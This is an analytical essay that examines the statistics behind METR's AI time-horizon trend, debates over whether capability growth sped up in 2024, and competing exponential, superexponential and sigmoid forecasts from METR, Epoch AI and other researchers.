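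A METR employee replied in the comments by replacing the logistic curves with straight lines. Some of the lines fitted very badly and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still rose exponentially. The employee attributed the trend mainly to the tasks' lengths being roughly evenly spread on a logarithmic axis and models' scores on them rising at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter estimated success near each task length separately, without assuming a formula for the whole curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. After these replies, shash42 leaned towards thinking that the logistic curve did not matter.

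The spacing of the tasks alone does not produce the trend either. Suppose models' true horizon doubles every year and, as before, models complete every task shorter than their horizon. Suppose also that two sets of tasks both extend to 30 hours. One has lengths evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, starting at one second, and the other has lengths evenly spaced in hours.

| Year | True horizon | Score with logarithmic spacing | Score with even spacing in hours |
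|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 71% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 83% | 13% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 95% | 53% |

The scores rise steadily on one set and exponentially on the other, but both sets give the same horizons, because an analyst who knows the task lengths can convert either score into a horizon. Logarithmic spacing turns steady gains in score into exponential growth in horizons, but it does not make the gains steady. If models stopped improving for a year, their horizons would stop growing, and if their scores rose half as fast, the doubling time would be twice as long.

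The trend would be automatic only if something kept scores rising at a constant rate. METR mostly adds models it expects to be among the best, and developers train their models on work similar to METR's tasks. Both practices make scores more likely to rise, but neither determines how fast they rise.

The calculation from accuracy alone also works only because models mostly fail on the longer tasks. It would give a model that solved only long tasks the same horizon as an equally accurate model that solved only short ones. METR's fit uses the result of each task, so it would show that the first model had no meaningful horizon.

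shash42 suspected that success in METR's original data depended on human time mainly for tasks under a minute. A commenter repeated the fit without METR's set of very short tasks. The average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 in the full set, but R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of task lengths gives a lower R². If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length could account for none of the variation. The relation between length and success is therefore real for longer tasks, although about half of the variation in their average success rates has other causes.

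The post's concern about small numbers is better founded. Only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range the leading models moved through in 2025, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Since METR had published descriptions of the tasks, developers could also have trained for them, deliberately or not.

### Two checks on human time

Nguyen and Fithian propose checking two things before interpreting a jump in the horizon. The first is predictiveness, or whether human time predicts how hard a task is for models. The second is comparability, or whether equal ratios of human time correspond to equal increases in difficulty throughout the range.

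METR's software tasks pass the predictiveness check overall but fail it for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where the fitted spline is nearly flat. They also fail the comparability check because, with the spline flat there, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those in the set.

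These fits also give each model an ability score, which need not be expressed in minutes. In the version of METR's method with the same β for every model, the logarithm of the horizon is the ability score divided by β. Nguyen and Fithian's fits need the spline to convert ability into human time. When they skipped this conversion and only shifted and rescaled the ability scores, the result almost reproduced METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996, and was visibly closer to METR's horizons than their converted horizons were.

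This agreement, which was not guaranteed, arises because a model's ability score depends on its results on all the tasks, and only some of them are in the flat stretch. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of ability with its axis labeled in minutes. The minutes are least accurate between 2 and 30, but the spacing of the models is well supported.

Ability scores of this kind have equal steps in a limited sense, because the same increase multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. With a β of 0.6, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^0.6, or 1.5. A model that completed a task 50% of the time would then complete it 60% of the time. A doubled horizon therefore corresponds to a definite change in the odds of success on METR's tasks, but the objection that success on tasks is not the same as capability still applies.

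### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

Nguyen and Fithian take the tasks and their human times as given. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), rejects both and concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace skilled workers. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it.

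METR scored the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result. That figure is good evidence that the headline horizons overstated what those models could do in real jobs, but it does not show that progress was slower. METR found similar trends on the messier and cleaner tasks, as a commenter noted under *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure.

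That essay points out that all of METR's tasks have answers a program can check, and such problems tend to be easier than open-ended ones and easier to train models on. METR's messiness scores cannot address this problem. The essay also questions whether time measures difficulty across different kinds of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard.

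Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited 140 testers, mostly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, which may have encouraged slow work. Only the fastest person on a task received a bonus, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. With three testers, the average chance of winning is one in three, so the expected bonus equals the pay for a third of the average time. A tester with no other paid work waiting could earn more by adding more than that to their own time, though it is unknown whether anyone did.

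If the task times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. But Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because a specialist may save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one. True growth would then be slower than estimated. Some of his other evidence suggests the opposite. METR watched 50 recordings and found that people spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing this overhead would shorten the short tasks most, which would make the estimated growth faster.

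In METR's statement, Kwa accepted that top engineers would be faster than the testers and that METR's horizon estimates are imprecise. He said he had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he stood by the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths that even errors related to task length would not affect it much.

A rough calculation supports him if the errors are moderate. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. If the human times are right for 2-second tasks but five times too long for 110-minute tasks, the true growth is 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time is about 260 days instead of 207. If the times for the longer tasks are overstated by a factor of 18, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own staff, the doubling time is about 320 days. Errors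 that large would matter for forecasts, but the horizon would still have grown nearly 200-fold.

### Horizons outside software

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other kinds of task in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR summarizes the results as similar exponential trends with very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives an example from one such benchmark, on which people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time completed just over 40%. Based on the software trend, those systems should have found two-minute tasks easy.

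The time a task takes humans can also fail to predict whether models succeed at it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Kwa and Cheng found the relation so weak on questions about videos that they doubted whether a horizon was meaningful there. Even within software, OpenAI found that models' success on a set of freelance jobs did not depend on the jobs' pay, which should roughly reflect the hours of work. Kwa wrote in METR's statement that he still did not know why.

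Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They wrote over 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the American economy, had 41 models attempt them, and asked people with experience of each job to rate the answers. The raters judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without changes. A tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job groups, length had no statistically detectable effect on success.

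In METR's formula, this corresponds to a β of about 0.12, a fifth of the value for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The curve may be flat partly because the human times were the raters' own estimates, and errors in human times flatten a success curve, as Barry found with METR's data. Mertens and colleagues also included only tasks where GPT-4 had judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, so the tasks least suited to AI are missing.

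When success depends little on task length, a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. With a β of 0.12, doubling the horizon raises a 50% success rate to only 52%, compared with 60% on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is more than twice as fast as METR's long-run trend, but the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points over a year.

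## Whether the trend sped up in 2024

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons doubled every 207 days, but METR's later figures give 89 days if the data begin in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year from then on. The evidence for some speed-up is fairly good, but estimates of its size depend heavily on which months and tasks the analyst includes.

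### Doubling times by starting date

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for its older and newer sets of tasks. Brackets show METR's bootstrap interval where it gave one.

| Data begin in | Older tasks | Growth in a year | Newer tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
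| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The lines are fitted only to models that set a record when they came out. METR counted 17 of these on the older tasks and 11 on the newer ones. It had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons to extend the newer line back to 2019. Two of the 11 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the 89-day figure is based on at most nine models.

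Part of the contrast comes from a pause in 2023. On the newer tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a new version's was 3.6 minutes that November. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, about 6.5 doublings above either. The doubling time is 151 days counting from March 2023, but 116 days counting from November 2023, because the later start leaves out the pause.

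The estimated speed-up also depends on which tasks are used. METR's new set lowered GPT-4's horizons and raised those of recent models, which steepened the trend line. On the older tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so the speed-up could be chance, but the interval for the newer tasks excludes that figure. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

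All these figures predate METR's correction of March 2026, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the last horizon removes about a third of a doubling and would lengthen the 116-day doubling time above to about 122 days. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's corrected fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. METR had also added newer models by then, so the small change from 131 days can't be attributed to the correction alone.

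### What it takes to show a change of slope

To show that growth sped up, an analyst has to estimate two slopes and the uncertainty of the difference between them. Short periods make this hard. If n points lie evenly over a period of length L and scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is about

σ·√12 / (L·√n).

A period a third as long also contains a third as many points, so the standard error of the slope is 3√3 (about 5.2) times as large. METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up, with a doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported it.

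Analysts also tend to choose the date of the break after seeing the data. Suppose they try ten dates, each with a 5% chance of showing a false break. If the tests were independent, at least one would show a false break about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. Searching for a date also exaggerates the size of the change, because analysts are more likely to pick dates at which chance adds to any real difference.

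Using only record-setting models introduces another bias, since a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record. If luck inflates every record equally, it raises the whole line without changing its slope. But the highest of many noisy scores is inflated more, on average, than the highest of a few, so the line steepens if developers start releasing models more often. With normally distributed errors, the highest score among two equally capable models is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest among ten is 1.54 too high. METR's intervals have typically covered a factor of about two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of half a doubling. Going from two models to ten would then add about half a doubling. Subtracting that from two years of growth would change the doubling time from 89 days to about 95, so this bias cannot account for much of the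 speed-up.

Every model takes the same tasks, so their horizon estimates also share errors. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models slightly more precise than the individual horizons. But an error confined to long tasks changes the slope of the recent part of the trend line, because only recent models can complete those tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a systematic error in the estimated times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

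Such an error would have to be large to explain the whole speed-up. Between November 2023 and November 2025 the horizon doubled 6.5 times, compared with 3.8 times at the long-run rate. To account for the difference, the recorded times of five-hour tasks would have to be too long by a factor of about six relative to those of four-minute tasks. If they were too long by a factor of two, the doubling time over those two years would be 137 days instead of 116.

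### A price trend that changed direction

Thousands of observations do not protect a trend from the choice of months. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices for the use of AI models and estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed. Zhu fitted the equation

ln p = α + β·θ + δ_t

to the prices in a window of several consecutive months, then moved the window forward a month and fitted it again. Here p is a model's price, θ its capability as estimated from benchmark scores, β the premium that buyers pay for capability, and δ_t the price level in month t. Each window supplies the price change between its last two months, and Zhu chained these changes into an index.

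Zhu calculated the index both per token and per completed task. The price per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. With seven-month windows, the price per token fell by about 40% a year while the price per task rose by about 60%. With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The two window lengths cover different periods, because a 13-month window needs a year of data before it gives a first price change. That left only five monthly changes for tasks. A rule fixed in advance selected the seven-month window, but Zhu withdrew the per-task result in a later revision. The intervals for the per-task trend included zero with both windows.

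The end date also affects the estimate. In the revision, the price per token fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.51 a year up to July 2026, or 0.73 if August is included. Zhu took nearly all the August prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and only nine of July's 295 price listings appeared again. The median change among the 203 models with a price in both months was zero, so most of the extra decline probably came from the change of source.

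Zhu's first version also shows how to compare two trends that share data. Treating the errors in the token and task trends as independent gave a difference of 1.00, with an interval from −0.07 to 2.07. Zhu then resampled the price listings, recalculated both trends from each resample and subtracted one from the other. This gave a difference of 0.98, with a narrower interval from 0.02 to 1.95 because some of the shared errors cancelled. The same approach would suit METR's data. An analyst would resample the tasks, estimate the slopes before and after 2024 from each resample, and measure how much their difference varies. This would account for the errors the two slopes share, unlike a check of whether two published intervals overlap.

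### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a date t₀:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

where b is the growth rate before the break and b + c the rate after it. A program tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and kept the one with the smallest squared error. This was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

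Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which add a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of misfit. Lower scores are better. The two-line fit scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for a single line. Epoch AI converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to one and 5.7 to one in favour of the two-line fit.

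For a sample of 17, the standard small-sample correction to AIC reduces the odds from 13.5 to about 4. Epoch AI also counted the break date as one parameter, but searching over dates gives a fit more freedom than an ordinary parameter does. Counting it as two parameters would reduce the BIC gap from 3.4 to 0.6, which is close to no preference between the models.

Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages somewhat overstate the support for two lines, because a resample of 17 points contains only about 11 different ones, and a flexible curve fits repeated points more easily. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. Resampling models does not capture errors that the models share because of the benchmarks.

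Epoch AI published the scores, so anyone can repeat the fit with particular models left out. The table shows the results of doing this with the break held at 8 April 2024.

| Record-setting models used | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Without Gopher (December 2021) | 7.3 | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Without GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 9.1 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
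| Without Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Only those from March 2022 on | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| Only those from March 2023 on | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Removing Gopher or GPT-3.5 changes the ratio most, but no single model is responsible for the speed-up. The starting date has a much larger effect. The index rose by almost 15 points in the three months between Gopher and GPT-3.5, but by less than one point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the same pause that appears in METR's horizons. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions change little without the models from before 2023. This holds for the existence of a speed-up but not for its size, and the last row has only two models before the break. The later rate of about 15 or 16 points a year is well supported, but the earlier rate is not.

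Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024. This is well below what comparing doubling times of 196 and 89 days suggests, partly because Epoch AI used METR's older tasks.

### Reasoning models and held-out data

Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), judged curves by how well they predicted later results. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earliest data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated these steps. It did this for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code.

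On every series except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, to work through a problem in text before answering, largely by rewarding correct results (reinforcement learning). These models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test on it could easily miss a change.

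Epoch AI addressed the problem of record-setters by choosing models in four ways, and the broad conclusions held each time. In one, it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another, it drew a line between successive records and read off a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

Epoch AI also left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. These included several curves that bend steadily upwards, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It describes the check as approximate, not as a formal test.

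### Whether both series share an artefact

The index and the horizons could both show a speed-up because of how their tests are linked. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 consist of mathematics, coding and other multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. If their success curves differ in shape from those of older benchmarks, the distance between old and new tests on the index may be wrong. Steady progress would then appear to change speed as models moved from the old tests to the new ones.

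METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The shortest are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54%. A two-point improvement per step therefore raises the score on 20-step tasks by 18 points, so scores could start rising faster even if the underlying rate of progress stays the same.

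The timing counts against this explanation for METR's data. GPT-4 had already passed the single-step tasks in March 2023, with a horizon of several minutes, and Epoch AI's break comes 19 months later. Any distortion more plausibly comes from tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 30 minutes on the older tasks.

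Growth after that point was still faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons on the older tasks doubled every 121 days. If the period ends five days earlier, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time is 160 days, so the estimate depends heavily on which model comes last.

WeirdML has no join between older and newer tests, so the artefact explanation predicts its straight line. A speed-up that was real but limited to certain kinds of task could also leave the line straight. Epoch AI notes that its other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Developers have trained models less for WeirdML's conditions, which rule out outside tools.

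### How strong the case is

The best argument that progress really sped up is that a known change in training happened at about the right time. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and the break in METR's horizons follows a month later. The break in the index appears to come too early, since the interval for its date ends on 19 August, before o1-preview's release. Epoch AI's requirement that the two lines meet could explain this. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, that requirement would place the break before the jump.

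The index and the horizons agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because both track largely the same models and so share the 2023 pause. The held-out predictions are better evidence, as is METR's corrected fit, whose doubling time stayed near 130 days when newer models were added.

Even a real speed-up may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The data up to early 2026 could not rule this out. The data also fit the steadily bending curves on Epoch AI's list about as well as they fit a break, so growth may have been speeding up gradually instead of changing once in 2024.

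## Exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off

If growth has been speeding up gradually, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. Other analysts expect the curve to level off. The choice of curve makes little difference to forecasts for models released within a few months, but it can move the forecast date of a month-long horizon by most of a year, or imply that models never reach it.

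METR draws an exponential because, according to its page of estimates, that curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

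### Moss's four curves

In the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss applied item-response theory to METR's newer tasks and compared four shapes for how the typical ability of new models depends on their release date t. In his analysis the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to ability, so ability that grows in a straight line gives an exponential horizon. The table shows his average forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

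| Ability over time | Fitted constants | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

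If ability grows linearly, horizons double every 4.3 months. Growing from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, which takes about 45 months. On the quadratic curve, the same increase takes 25 months because each doubling is shorter than the last. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none includes the differences between the rows.

Moss scored the four curves by expected log predictive density, a cross-validation measure that sums the log probabilities a fit assigns to observations left out one at a time. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. The average squared gap between predicted and actual success was about 0.067 for all four curves.

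This test is not well suited to comparing growth curves. Moss allowed each model's ability to differ from the curve by a random amount, because models released on the same day can differ in ability. If the analyst leaves out one of a model's results, its results on other tasks still indicate its ability, and the growth curve adds very little to the prediction. The curves would therefore probably get similar scores even if one described the trend noticeably better. Leaving out whole models, preferably the newest, would be a harder test, and Epoch AI did something similar with its eight curves.

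Moss bases his conclusion on the score and on a test of a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. He started with a range of plausible dates for that curve, and using all the data hardly changed the range.

Simple algebra shows why a bend is so hard to detect. Take a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a quadratic that meets it at the beginning and end of a period of length L. The gap between them at time t is

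c·t·(t − L)

where c measures the bend. Halfway through the period the quadratic is c·L²/4 below the line, and at time 2L it is 2c·L² above it, which is eight times as far. Suppose that L is three years and that the quadratic dips half a doubling below the line, about the usual error in a single model's horizon. Three years after the data end, it predicts horizons four doublings, or 16 times, longer than the line does.

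Results from future models could distinguish between Moss's curves fairly soon. The quadratic reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027 on average, and the linear curve reaches it ten months later. Those ten months are 2.3 doublings, so in November 2027 the linear curve predicts a horizon only a fifth as long. A few models would be enough to detect a difference of that size, provided that METR had tasks long enough to measure their horizons.

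The fitted power law bends upwards, which Moss took as evidence against growth slower than exponential. The saturating curve fits just as well because an S-curve in ability also bends upwards before it flattens. Acceleration in the data so far therefore does not rule out a later plateau.

### Adding the older models

Moss's main analysis used only the models that METR had tested on its newer tasks. In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves seemed to fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that a linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit best over the whole period.

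Moss then refitted the curves to all of METR's models. The predictive scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, so adding the older models did not rule out any of the curves on this test. The full data also has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fits well. All four curves may therefore be wrong for the full period, and the scores only compare them with each other. Moss preferred to forecast from the newer data, partly because of the kink.

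Moss had wanted to try two straight lines with a break between them but left them out because the computation took too long. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted them in a comment, and also allowed for errors in the human times, which Moss had treated as exact. The break fell in early 2024, close to the one Epoch AI found in its capabilities index, and ability rose more than seven times as fast after it as before. Korenblit then calculated how much weight each fit should get in a combined prediction. Compared with the straight line, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

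### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

The best-known case for a plateau comes from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The formula is

H = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection, the date at which the horizon gains the most minutes per day. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid would put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they released their paper.

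They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their account, developers first improved base models by adding data and parameters, and these gains slowed as scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason then started a new burst of progress, which will slow in turn. They wrote the horizon as

H = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

where B is base ability, R is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. R counts only for models trained to reason. When both B and R are sigmoids, the fit puts the inflection of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026.

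They supported this idea with a theorem about a product of k equal sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced in time. Long before its inflection, each sigmoid grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each inflection then removes one factor from the growth, so the rate falls from k to k − 1 and so on down to zero. With two sigmoids, the doubling time doubles after the first inflection.

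A plateau can therefore follow a long period of nearly exponential growth. But the theorem also implies that doubling times lengthen before the plateau, whereas METR's have shortened since 2024. The fitted formula can produce a speed-up only because the reasoning term switches on with OpenAI's o1-preview, instead of growing from the start as the theorem assumes.

### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, in minutes, on the horizons used to fit them. The square root of that error gives the size of a typical miss.

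| Curve | What the fit minimized | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | Misfit to single task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Misfit to single task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
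| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Misfit to single task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid was the only curve chosen to minimize the number in the third column, which gave it a large advantage. It also has three constants, while METR's exponential has two, and nobody tested either curve on new models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged all of this and called the comparison unfair.

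The last row gives another reason not to treat the errors as evidence about growth. If γ₂ is close to zero, the formula with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's curve. Yet its typical error is three times as large. The errors seem to depend more on what each program minimized than on which shape is closer to the truth.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives the oldest models very little weight in the fit. A 10% error is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a 162-minute horizon, but only a fifth of a second for GPT-2, which has a 2-second horizon. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025 can pass through 162 minutes at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That curve puts the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 1.3 minutes, although METR measured 8.5 on the same tasks, and GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second.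 The GPT-2 error is over 16 doublings on a logarithmic axis, but neither error adds much to the total in minutes.

The bend at the top, in contrast, depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out more than three months after GPT-5 and had a horizon only 18% longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later. METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for it on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, but Opus 4.5 is not among the 15 models.

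### The ceiling and the models that followed

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fitted inflection date implies a maximum horizon. That date falls between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. On the older tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and either 92 or 110 minutes for o3, depending on the version of its data. If the sigmoid is between 92 and 137 minutes at its inflection point, its ceiling is between 184 and 274 minutes, or about 3.1 to 4.6 hours.

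METR measured later models on its newer task set, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the task set. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage gives 4.8 to 7.1 hours. This adjustment favours the sigmoid, because Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%.

| Model | METR published its horizon | Horizon | Ceiling on the same tasks |
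|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.1–4.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4.8–7.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 4.8–7.1 hours |

The fitted inflection of June 2025 was almost certainly wrong, although no single row is conclusive. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which contains the whole range of ceilings. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7.2 hours without the public tasks, and to 5.3 hours in the version of Barry's analysis for METR (2026) that also corrects for noise in the human times. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but even a horizon half that long would be above the ceiling.

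The formula with base and reasoning ability held up better at first, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon would by then have doubled slightly more than once from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, reaching 5 to 6 hours on the older tasks or about 9 hours on the newer ones. Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that in May. The long-run exponential and the predicted plateau were therefore both too low, which is consistent with a speed-up since 2024.

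### Whether the data can exclude a plateau

Ge and colleagues also made a narrower claim, that the data alone are not enough to tell whether growth will stay exponential or plateau. Their predicted date was wrong, but that does not refute this claim. They described continued exponential growth as plausible, and wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

The formula for the sigmoid supports them. Long before the inflection, it is almost equal to

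H = K·e^(−k·t₀)·e^(kt)

which is an exponential. Doubling the ceiling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged, so early data cannot show whether the ceiling is one day or one decade. When the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. At the inflection it is below by a factor of two, which is about METR's usual margin of error for one model. Growth could pass its inflection some time before anyone could be confident that it had.

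The same algebra casts doubt on any exact inflection date estimated from an early fit. METR had given this instability as a reason not to fit a logistic curve at all. It is a good reason not to publish a fitted ceiling, but it does not rule out a nearby ceiling.

The International Conference on Machine Learning later listed the paper as a position paper under a firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". This version keeps the claim that the inflection has passed. Its abstract still describes the aim as showing how fragile the forecasts are, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate them. The title goes well beyond what an in-sample fit to 15 models can support.

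In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the Pennsylvania forecast as his main example of a plateau predicted too early, and showed that the next model released was far above the curve. He also cited the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that birth rates would stop falling, and energy forecasters, who predicted each year that the growth of solar power would stop. He argued that every exponential must flatten eventually, but seldom does so at the moment someone analyses it. These are selected failures, though he also gives a counterexample, airspeed records, which did level off.

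Alexander suggested that people who know nothing about the cause of a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For a seven-year-old trend, this rule gives a probability of 7/(7 + s) that it will continue for at least s more years. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

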